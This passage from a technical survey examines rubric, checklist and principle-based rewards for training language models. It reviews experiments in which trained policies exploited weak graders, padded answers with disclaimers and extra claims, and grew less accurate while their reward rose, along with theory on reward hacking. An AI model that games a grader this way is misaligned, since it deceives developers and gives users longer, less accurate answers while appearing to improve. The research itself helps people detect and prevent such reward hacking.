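| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest improvements were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. At least one of the two dropout rates helped in every row, though neither was best in all of them. Dropout did little harm on the training subjects, where rewards stayed close to those without it.

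The decline slowed but did not stop. The largest science policies all peaked near step 200, with scores between 67.5% and 69.8%. By step 600, the one without dropout had fallen 21.5 points from its peak, and the one with 50% dropout had fallen 16.4. Stopping any of these runs near step 200 would have produced a better policy than continuing to step 600 with dropout. But a developer watching only the training reward would have had no reason to stop, because it averaged about 95% or more late in training in all three runs. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who cannot regularly check their policies with a stronger grader, but it is a poor substitute for those checks.

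### Checking one model with another

A stronger grader makes a useful check only if it is right more often than the grader it checks. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that both kinds of verdict count equally:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
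| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel matched the experts better than the weak grader did, but only about as well as the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. There is therefore little reason to assume that the panel is right when it rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credits, and the exploitation rates of 15 to 28% under the strong grader are better read as rates of disagreement than of error. The three panel members agree on 95 to 97% of verdicts, but this could reflect shared biases as well as accuracy. The experts also judged answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained against a grader, so the test does not cover the answers that the panel is most likely to misjudge.

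The growing gap under weak graders is harder to dismiss. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the reference grader would shift all its scores by about the same amount, so it could not make them fall while the training grader's scores rise. Errors that changed along with the policy could, and they accept that their comparison alone cannot rule this out. The regrading at Meta has a similar limit, because Qwen3-32B did both the original grading, which gave undeserved points, and the regrading, which removed them.

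CHERRL depends less on a reference grader's judgement, because the team knows exactly which preference it planted. Its "clean" score still comes from a language model, which may have other faults. On IFBench, the policy rewarded for praising itself followed instructions less well after training than before. This result depends least on a model's judgement, because a program can check IFBench's instructions, such as how many times a word must appear.

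## What a correct grader still misses

A grader judges only the criteria it receives. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the rubric awards points for advice on fluids, fever medicine and when to see a doctor. An answer can cover all three and still recommend a dose that is too high for a child. If no criterion concerns wrong doses, the grader is right to award full marks. The fault is in the rubric, so a more accurate grader would give the same score.

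Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this fault in the medical policy they had trained against their strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The same models judged both times, so a difference in judge capability cannot explain the reversal.

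In the comparison without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The averages show what the policy gained and lost (the changes come from unrounded ratings):

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
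| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

For these ratings, the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so an answer three times as long gets a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is false. This is defensible in medicine, where one wrong dose can do harm, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. The judges were also language models, and the team had compared them with human experts only on single criteria, never on whole answers. The 78.4% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would prefer the untrained model. Still, each of the three judges, taken alone, preferred the untrained model on 68 to 73% of prompts.

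A stronger grader reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by about 2.3 points when the policy trained against the weak grader and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points. The drop was smallest in science with the strong grader, but even there the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

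### Presence criteria and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward content too much and punish faults too little. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. An absence criterion penalises an error or unwanted content. The team had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics, then measured how much of the available credit the policy earned on each kind before and after training:

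| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Credit before | Credit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
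| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

(The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group.)

Credit for safety disclaimers rose by almost 35 points, the largest gain in the table, while the judges' safety rating fell slightly. A policy can add "consult a healthcare provider" to any answer, even an unsafe one.

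The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. To see whether length and errors were correlated with the rubric score, the team compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training. Hard prompts produce both low rubric scores and many errors, so pooling all the prompts would have made it look as if satisfying the rubric prevents errors. Within a prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false, however, had almost no correlation with presence criteria (−0.01). This suggests that the extra errors came mostly from making more claims, rather than from individual claims becoming less reliable.

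Mahmoud and colleagues accept that these correlations do not establish the cause. Establishing it would require training a second policy on rubrics with a different balance, which they did not do. They repeated the analysis on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria. On those prompts, the overall rating that judges gave without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points, and they present the milder results as consistent with the better balance. But that balance does not explain the ratings, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the judges never saw them. The different prompts are a more likely reason.

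HealthBench shows that an outside benchmark can miss the same problems a rubric misses. The trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, but judges without a rubric rated its answers to the same prompts slightly worse overall. A developer who used that score as an independent check would have seen only an improvement.

### Adding criteria against errors

The obvious remedy is to write more absence criteria, and the fever rubric shows where they can help. Suppose it gives 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for advising fluids and 2 for covering fever medicine. A short, true answer that leaves out the medicine scores $8/10 = 0.80$. A full answer with a false dose scores $10/10 = 1.00$, the same as a full answer with the right dose, so training on this score doesn't favor the right dose.

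Now add a criterion with a weight of −5 for giving a false dose. The absolute weights add up to 15, and an answer earns 5 points by avoiding the fault:

| Answer | Original rubric | New criterion, error noticed | New criterion, error missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and true | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Full, with a false dose | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Full and true | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the grader notices the error, the ranking is right. If it misses the error, the false answer still beats the short one. To find how often the grader has to notice, let $p$ be the chance that it flags the false dose and $q$ the chance that it wrongly flags the short answer. The short answer earns more on average only if

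$$5\,(p - q) > 2$$

so $p$ must exceed $q$ by more than 40 percentage points. A larger weight would lower this threshold, but it would also make each false alarm more costly to a true answer. The threshold also assumes that $p$ stays fixed, but $p$ may fall as the policy learns which false claims its grader misses.

Confirming that an answer contains nothing false is harder than confirming that it mentions fluids, because the grader has to check every claim and know the facts rather than find one sentence. A criterion that names a particular error is easier to apply, but somebody must foresee that error, and Mahmoud and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the ways an answer might mislead.

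Giving more weight to the existing absence criteria would not have been enough either. During training, credit for presence criteria rose by 14.9 points, while credit for absence criteria fell by 2.0. Given those changes, absence criteria would have needed about 88% of the weight for the trained policy to earn a lower reward than the untrained model. This is only a rough guide, because a policy trained under other weights would have behaved differently. But it indicates that the existing absence criteria detected little of the decline that the judges saw without the rubrics, so new criteria would have to cover faults that the old ones left out.

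Conciseness, which fell furthest, is easy to measure because a program can count words without judging facts. DeepMind gave Sparrow a programmed reward for conciseness in addition to its rule and preference scores. A length penalty would have discouraged padding and might have reduced false claims by reducing claims overall, but it penalises true sentences as much as false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest reweighting, targeted negative criteria and rubrics that change during training, but leave all three for later experiments.

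### What theory predicts about omissions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the machine's reward covers only $J < L$ of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The machine keeps improving the attributes in its reward.

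Their example is a system that recommends content. People value four attributes equally: advertising revenue ($A$), quality of engagement ($B$), diversity of content ($C$) and the community's well-being ($D$). Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares:

$$U = A + B + C + D, \qquad A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$$

The reward covers only $A$ and $B$, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose, with invented starting values, that $A$ and $B$ begin at 3 and the other two at 6.4, and that no attribute can fall below zero:

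| Stage | $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout training, but the true value rises at first and then falls below where it began, so early progress is poor evidence that further training is safe.

The general theorem has no floor at zero. Its main condition is that the feasible states above any given level of true value form a bounded set, so pushing any attribute far enough does more harm than good. If an attribute omitted from the reward can also fall low enough, continued optimisation takes the true value below any given level. This happens whichever attributes the reward covers and however the machine optimises it.

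The theorem applies well to conciseness, because a reader's attention is limited and a longer, more complete answer uses more of it. It applies less well to factual correctness, because a policy could in principle become both more complete and more accurate. The theorem also concerns optimisation without limit, while training stops after a finite number of steps. It therefore gives a reason to expect an eventual decline, but no estimate of when the decline will begin.

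Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes can help. One is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, which makes each gain in the reward a real gain. But nobody has a list of the omitted attributes. The KL penalty is a crude substitute, since it limits overall drift from the starting model without protecting any particular quality. Mahmoud and colleagues used this penalty with a small weight, and the answers still nearly tripled in length.

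The other change is for the person to replace the reward at regular intervals with one that covers the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the machine moves slowly between updates and never needlessly sacrifices an omitted attribute. Without the second condition, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off at once. The result is a theoretical argument for revising rules while a policy trains.

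#### When a reward cannot be hacked

An incomplete reward would be safe under any amount of optimisation if raising it could never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a reward unhackable. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns from the written rules and $J_2(\pi)$ the average true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

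$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In that case, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the written reward and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the written reward leaves out only the kitchen, a higher score can never make the owner worse off. If it also leaves out the bedroom, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone (1 point to the owner) to cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (2 points). Roughly, omissions are harmless as long as their combined value is no more than that of any single item that remains. The original fever rubric fails this test if avoiding a dangerous dose is worth more than the 2 points for covering medicine.

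That kind of safety disappears once policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, an unhackable written reward must either be constant, and so teach nothing, or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. The idea behind the proof is to mix policies. Take the best and the worst policy, which must be the same under both rewards if the pair is unhackable, and build mixtures that follow the best one some fraction of the time. Suppose that another policy, $\pi$, earns as much as the 30% mixture under the written reward but as much as the 70% mixture under the true reward. Then the 50% mixture beats $\pi$ on the written reward and loses to it on the true one, so the pair is hackable. The only way to avoid this is for $\pi$ to match the same mixture under both rewards. Since that must hold for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies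 identically. (This version of the argument allows a policy to pick one behaviour and stick to it. The paper needs a longer proof for policies that randomise afresh at each step.)

The result is relevant to language models because they sample their answers at random, although the proof assumes a finite environment. The problem remains even among policies whose written reward is close to the maximum. If only a finite list of policies is considered, some useful unhackable reward always exists. A developer choosing between a few finished versions of a model is in that position, but the theorem does not guarantee that the developer's own rubric is unhackable.

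Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because a single badly ranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never reach either one. A robot that solves climate change instead of washing the dishes would earn a low written reward and a high true one, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover this. Flawed rewards also don't always lead to harm in experiments. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a 2022 study, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards, and Skalse and colleagues report that hacking occurred with five of them.

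*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers worry about. It starts from a written reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and counts optimisation as hacking only if the new policy ends up with less true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. If we treat the judges' overall rating without a rubric as the true reward, the medical policy meets the inequality, because its rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure the correlation that the definition also requires.

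### Harms that no rule mentions

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts flawed rewards by the mistake behind them. A reward is misweighted if it measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance, as in rubrics that give 8.6% of their weight to errors. It has the wrong scope if it measures the right thing over too small a domain, and the wrong ontology if it measures something that only resembles the goal. Sparrow's rules had problems of scope and ontology, and they also left out some harms entirely.

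Glaese and colleagues did not intend Sparrow's 23 rules to be complete. To find harms that the specific rules missed, they asked some participants to make the untrained base model break a general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". The instructions listed the specific rules as examples. At least 19 of the 566 conversations (about 3%) contained a harm that no specific rule covered, and all of these harms involved misinformation or hazardous information.

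This figure is better read as a minimum for the gaps in the rules, since it includes only the harms that participants thought of and managed to elicit. It is weak evidence of how often Sparrow caused unlisted harm, because the participants were trying to provoke the model, they were talking to the base model, and about half of them got a version with a less safe prompt.

A developer could keep the general rule as a catch-all and have the grader use it to fill gaps in the specific rules. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes a similar arrangement in law. People often leave a contract incomplete because foreseeing every case is impossible or too expensive, and they expect a third party with better information, such as a court, to fill the gaps later.

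A general rule against harm is vaguer than specific ones. When two people judged the same conversation, their agreement on whether it broke any specific harm rule was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the general rule, it was 0.37. Participants probing the general rule also seldom thought of some listed harms, such as financial advice. Glaese and colleagues therefore see the general rule as a way to discover new specific rules. A developer who used it directly as a reward would be training on judgements that people agreed on less than those about the specific rules.

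#### Bias across many answers

A model asked to name some notable scientists may list five men. That answer on its own doesn't break a rule against stereotypes. If the model gives similar lists to thousands of users, its answers as a whole are biased, but a grader that receives one conversation at a time can't detect the bias.

The Sparrow team measured this kind of bias with sets of questions that have both a stereotyped and an unstereotyped answer. A score of 1 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer, −1 means it never does, and 0 means it gives both equally often. On one set, Winogender, the score rose from 0.06 for the base model to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. On another, BBQ, some passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the right reply is "I don't know". The average score on those questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of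 11 categories, including age, disability and physical appearance.

The increases are small, and much of the one on BBQ seems to have come from Sparrow saying "I don't know" less often. A preference reward model that favours helpful answers could easily cause this by giving that answer a low score. The evidence is also harder to interpret because training had failed to improve Sparrow on the rule against stereotypes, even in single conversations. A perfect grader for that rule might have reduced some of the bias, but it would still have passed the list of five male scientists.

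One possible remedy is to write rules about sets of answers. For example, a rule could require that an answer stay the same when only the sex or nationality of the person in the question changes, and a grader could compare the two answers. This works only for comparisons somebody has thought to make. It also needs more than one answer for each judgement, whereas Sparrow's rule scores and the rubric rewards each apply to one conversation.

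#### Supported by evidence, but false

When Sparrow showed a web passage as evidence, participants judged the answer both plausible and supported by the passage 78% of the time. They did not have to check the facts elsewhere.

An answer can be fully supported by the source it cites and still be false. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, Sparrow replied that they burn them down, and cited a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451* that supported this answer. The fault lies in the standard, which measures support from a source instead of truth, though the two usually go together.

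To measure truth more directly, members of the team checked the claims in 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the base model, which could not search:

| Model | True or mostly true | Fully true |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63% | 44% |
| Sparrow | 82% | 63% |

Sparrow was clearly more accurate, so rewarding support did more than teach it to add citations to false answers. But more than a third of its rated answers were not fully true. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 78%, which comes from different conversations and covers only answers with evidence. The questions were also not meant to trick Sparrow, and the team reports that anyone who tries can easily find incorrect answers. Participants found the model trustworthy in 69% of conversations, up from 54%, so a false answer with a citation may have been more likely to convince them.

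Another criterion could require the source to be factual and reliable. This would probably have been enough to catch the answer about firemen, since the quoted passage itself mentions a novel. It would help less with another of Sparrow's answers, which explained what the lines on a person's palm mean and cited a palm-reading guide. The guide did contain those claims, and nothing in the quoted passage marked them as false, so a grader would have to know that palm reading doesn't work to reject the answer.

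## How much of human judgement written criteria reproduce

A rubric with gaps can still be a better reward than the alternatives, because a preference reward model also has gaps, and nobody can find them by reading it. To measure how much of human judgement written criteria capture, some researchers train policies on criteria and on other rewards and compare the results. Others check how many existing human choices a few written principles can reproduce.

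### Rubrics compared with a single overall mark

Gunjal and colleagues compared their medical and science rubrics with two simpler rewards. In both, the grader marked each answer from 1 to 10 without any criteria, but in the second it could compare the answer with a reference answer. The policy (Qwen2.5-7B), the grader (GPT-4o-mini) and the training method stayed the same, so the results differ only because of what the grader received.

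The best rubric version improved scores over the unguided mark by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 7% improvement would raise a score of 35 to about 37.5.

The scoring on HealthBench closely resembles the training reward. Physicians wrote its rubrics, but GPT-4o-mini applied them, as it did in training, so a policy that had learned to get undeserved credit from GPT-4o-mini could get it again in the test. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because only the chosen option counts. The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is therefore more reliable, though it covers only correctness.

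A second experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no guidance | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

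Giving the grader a reference answer closes about two-thirds of the gap between unguided grading and grading with the best rubric. A rubric written without a reference answer did only 0.3 points better than grading with a reference answer and no rubric, although the paper reports this difference as significant. Much of a rubric's value here seems to be that the grader learns from it what a good answer contains. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the best machine-written ones, even though physicians also wrote the test's rubrics.

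Removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The wording of the criteria may also have contributed. They write that pitfall criteria describe something to achieve, but their printed instructions for writing rubrics tell the writer to list faults, such as "Does not mention ...", so a grader could easily have scored some of them backwards.

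The team also tested graders on about 3,000 pairs of medical answers. Each pair had a clinician-approved answer and a version that the language model o3 had made worse. Graders of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and small graders improved most. The paper describes this as better alignment with human preferences. But o3 had worsened the answers in easily named ways, such as removing a warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. Rubrics are well suited to detecting such faults, so the test probably overstates how well they would predict people's choices between two ordinary answers.

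These experiments support the claim that criteria help a language model grade answers. None of them included a preference reward model, so they don't show whether criteria are better than a reward learned from human choices.

### Checklists compared with preference reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the second claim. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat. The model first read several answers of varying quality, then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight. The same model scored answers on every item from 0 to 100, averaged over 25 attempts. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as a required keyword, the team averaged the program's result with the model's score.

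The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. The team trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes the higher-scoring answer in a pair more likely and the other less likely. For comparison, the team repeated the training with pairs ranked by two leading preference reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and ArmoRM (8 billion), and by the same 72-billion-parameter grader without a checklist.

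| Source of the ranking | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Grader without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Grader with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

(IFEval scores are for strict marking of whole prompts, FollowBench scores are for meeting every constraint, and AlpacaEval scores include a correction for length.)

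Checklists were the only source that never lowered a score, but whether they beat preference reward models depends on the test. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench check answers against explicit constraints, which is close to what the checklists rewarded. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare whole answers with those of a GPT-4 model, and Skywork did best on both. Part of its lead comes from longer answers, since correcting for length cuts its AlpacaEval lead over checklists from 8.6 points to 4.4. The rest could reflect qualities that the checklists left out, or other habits that the language model judging the answers rates highly.

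The fairest comparison is between the 72-billion-parameter grader with and without a checklist. Adding the checklist improved the policy on every test, by 3.6 to 8.0 points. Skywork and ArmoRM are much smaller than this grader, so in comparisons with them the checklists also benefited from the grader's size.

The Arena-Hard result differs from one by Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who got a better policy on Arena Hard v2 by training with principles than by training with a preference reward model. The difference may arise because many of their principles concern general qualities such as clarity. A checklist mostly covers what one instruction requires, so it captures less of why a reader would prefer one acceptable answer to another. This explanation is tentative because the two teams also used different models.

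#### Predicting choices and training a policy

Viswanathan and colleagues also tested how well checklist scores predict which answer is better on RewardBench, a collection of labelled pairs:

| Category | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat | 80.7% | 89.9% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 71.4% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Reasoning | 88.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% |

Checklists did worst on safety, and the team does not offer them as a replacement for safety training. For example, a checklist drawn from a request for malware would list what working malware needs, so a refusal would fail most of its items.

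The grader with a checklist did worse on RewardBench but trained the better policy on three of the five tests. One possible reason is that in training, unlike in RewardBench, both answers come from the same policy and may differ only in whether they meet one requirement. A checklist directs the grader to that requirement. When rating Spanish translations of a greeting, the grader without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a string of garbled text in several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

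Another example from the paper, in which the instruction was to write a sentence containing the word "dense", is harder to interpret. One sentence described a forest with trees so close together that they blocked the sunlight, and the other described a forest floor under a "thick, lush layer of dense vegetation". With the checklist, the grader gave both about 97 points because each was grammatical and used the word. Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0, a difference the paper treats as oversensitivity. But a careful reader might also prefer the first sentence, because the second uses three adjectives to say much the same thing. The checklist can't capture that preference, and we can't tell from Skywork's scores alone whether the difference reflects taste or noise.

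The checklists also needed a more general criterion. In early experiments, some policies wrote an overview of the requested answer instead of the answer itself. The team then added a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and suit the context in tone. This requirement named no particular fact or format and relied largely on the grader's own judgement. The policy also had little opportunity to find further loopholes, because it trained on a fixed set of pairs instead of continually writing new answers for the grader to score.

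### Extracting principles from people's choices

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from people's choices and look for a short constitution that reproduces them:

$$\max_{c}\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a language model $M$ makes when it has the constitution $c$. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two are the same, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles, usually five. The method has five steps:

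1. A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles that are similar in meaning.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons. Each time, it picks an answer or declares the principle irrelevant.
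5. The program discards principles that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct picks minus incorrect ones and keeps the top $n$.

For example, a principle that leads to 30 correct picks and 18 incorrect ones has a net score of 12. When the team replaced testing and filtering with random selection, agreement on one dataset fell from 66% to 41%. But the 10% threshold also removes any principle that matters only in rare cases, such as a rule about drug doses in a collection of everyday questions.

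The main test used AlpacaEval's human data, in which four people had labelled each comparison and the majority decided. The team extracted principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. It then repeated the experiment with every label reversed, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one. The figures are averages over six runs:

| Labels | Model | Agreement without principles | Agreement with principles |
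|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Original | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Reversed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% |

With the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more often without the principles than with them, so we can learn little about the principles from the 68.5%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the list distracted GPT-4o from subtler considerations.

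The reversed labels are more informative because GPT-4o's usual verdicts mostly disagree with them. The principles raised its agreement by almost 40 points, bringing it close to the 72.3% it would reach if each of its usual verdicts were reversed. In a larger test with 324 comparisons, agreement rose less, from 34% to 61%.

However, the principles may not describe people's standard in any detail. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles can make a model adopt an opposite role, reversing its judgement even on matters that no principle mentions. If so, most of the standard still comes from the model, and the principles only reverse it. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved when given the same principles as GPT-4o, so the result depends heavily on which model applies them.

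A cleaner test uses artificial preferences about which a model has no strong prior opinion. When the hidden rules were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry, the extracted principles raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement from 38% to 87%. The 87% may be somewhat high because the team tested the principles on the same 30 comparisons it had extracted them from. Still, the method can evidently recover simple rules when they exist.

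#### What the principles leave unexplained

Using its five principles, GPT-4o matched the original human labels on 68.5% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the labels. Suppose, for illustration, that each annotator picks the answer most people would prefer 75% of the time. A majority of four annotators, with ties settled at random, would then pick that answer about 84% of the time, so even a perfect description of the general preference could not match the labels more often than that. On this assumption, 68.5% is slightly more than halfway from guessing (50%) to the best possible result.

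People also want different things. PRISM is a collection of conversations rated by people from many countries. Findeis and colleagues selected comparisons from two groups of PRISM annotators whose preferences differed from the average, and extracted principles for each:

| Choices made by | No principles | Group A's principles | Group B's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
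| Group B | 57.1% | 37.9% | 61.5% |

Group A's principles favoured concise answers, while Group B's often favoured more detail. Anyone combining them into one constitution would have to specify when each preference applies, or choose one group's. The samples were small (30 and 80 comparisons), and the team extracted and tested the principles on the same comparisons, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast. Principles extracted from judgements of helpfulness also transferred poorly to judgements of harmlessness, and vice versa.

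Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used a consensus filter that removed far more principles than any of their other filters, which suggests a similar diversity. Annotators who approve of the same answer may have noticed different things about it, although differences in wording must account for some of the removals.

The remaining disagreement could come from standards that people apply but the principles omit. The 4-point drop in GPT-4o's agreement may reflect this, but agreement also varied by about 3 points from run to run. Findeis and colleagues accept that a constitution loses information and that a reward model may be better when accuracy matters most. With so little data, however, fine-tuning a small reward model on the same comparisons gave no clear advantage. The model reached 69.2%, less than a point above the five principles.

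#### Why agreement does not reveal people's reasons

One extracted principle selects the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97% of the comparisons in a sample from Chatbot Arena and matched people's choice in 57.1% of those cases. Few annotators can have meant to reward excessive length, but longer answers often contain more useful detail, so people looking for detail could have made the same choices.

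Findeis and colleagues say that their method does not establish causes, and that different constitutions can fit the same data equally well. On the original AlpacaEval labels, three of the six runs produced a principle favouring verbose or redundant answers, but another constitution contained one favouring concise answers. A developer who ran the method once might have drawn either conclusion.

Whether a principle describes a cause of people's choices or only a correlate matters once the principle is used as a reward. In a fixed set of answers, length and useful detail tend to occur together, so either one predicts which answer people choose. A policy rewarded for length can add length without adding useful detail, and the principle then stops predicting what people want. To separate the effects of length and detail, a developer would need comparisons in which the longer answer contains no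 more useful detail than the shorter one.

Extracted principles are still useful for finding faults in preference data. For example, a principle that favours numbered lists matched 73.4% of the AlpacaEval choices to which it applied. Even if the annotators had other reasons for those choices, a preference reward model trained on them could learn to reward lists, and the developer would know to check for that.

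### Qualities that resist listing

Mu and colleagues concede that a high-quality essay is harder to divide into easily judged parts than a refusal. A developer could require a clear thesis, evidence for each claim and no slang, but a dull essay can satisfy all three. Coherence depends on how the parts fit together, so a grader cannot confirm it by finding a particular sentence. A good essay can also break a sensible rule, for instance by withholding its thesis until the end.

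Such qualities are still easy to name. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA observe that the most popular comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, whereas on a mathematics forum it tends to be the correct one. A developer could write "is funny" as a criterion, but the grader would still have to decide what is funny, so the criterion would reproduce human judgement only as far as the grader already shared it. The same applies to one-word principles such as "clarity", because naming a quality can help the grader considerably but does not define it.

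Both training comparisons described earlier relied on this kind of judgement. In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics worked best when the grader weighed them as a whole, and the checklists included a general requirement about relevance and tone. These results are good evidence that giving a grader written criteria helps, but weaker evidence that the criteria contain the whole standard.

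#### Combining rules with human preferences

Mu and colleagues propose combining rules with human preference data, as they already did for safe requests. Rules would enforce requirements that are easy to check, such as a ban on slang in an essay, and preference data would cover qualities that are hard to quantify, such as overall coherence.

The argument for combining the two rewards is that they fail in different places. Preference data can teach a policy rhythm, humour or tact without anyone defining them, and rules can correct specific habits that annotators reward by mistake. The combined reward also did little damage to general ability in the safety experiments. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the policy trained with rules scored 74.4% and the helpful-only policy 75.9%, each with a standard error of just under a percentage point. None of the team's four ability tests, including MMLU,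 measures essay quality, so the proposal remains untested on the example that motivated it.

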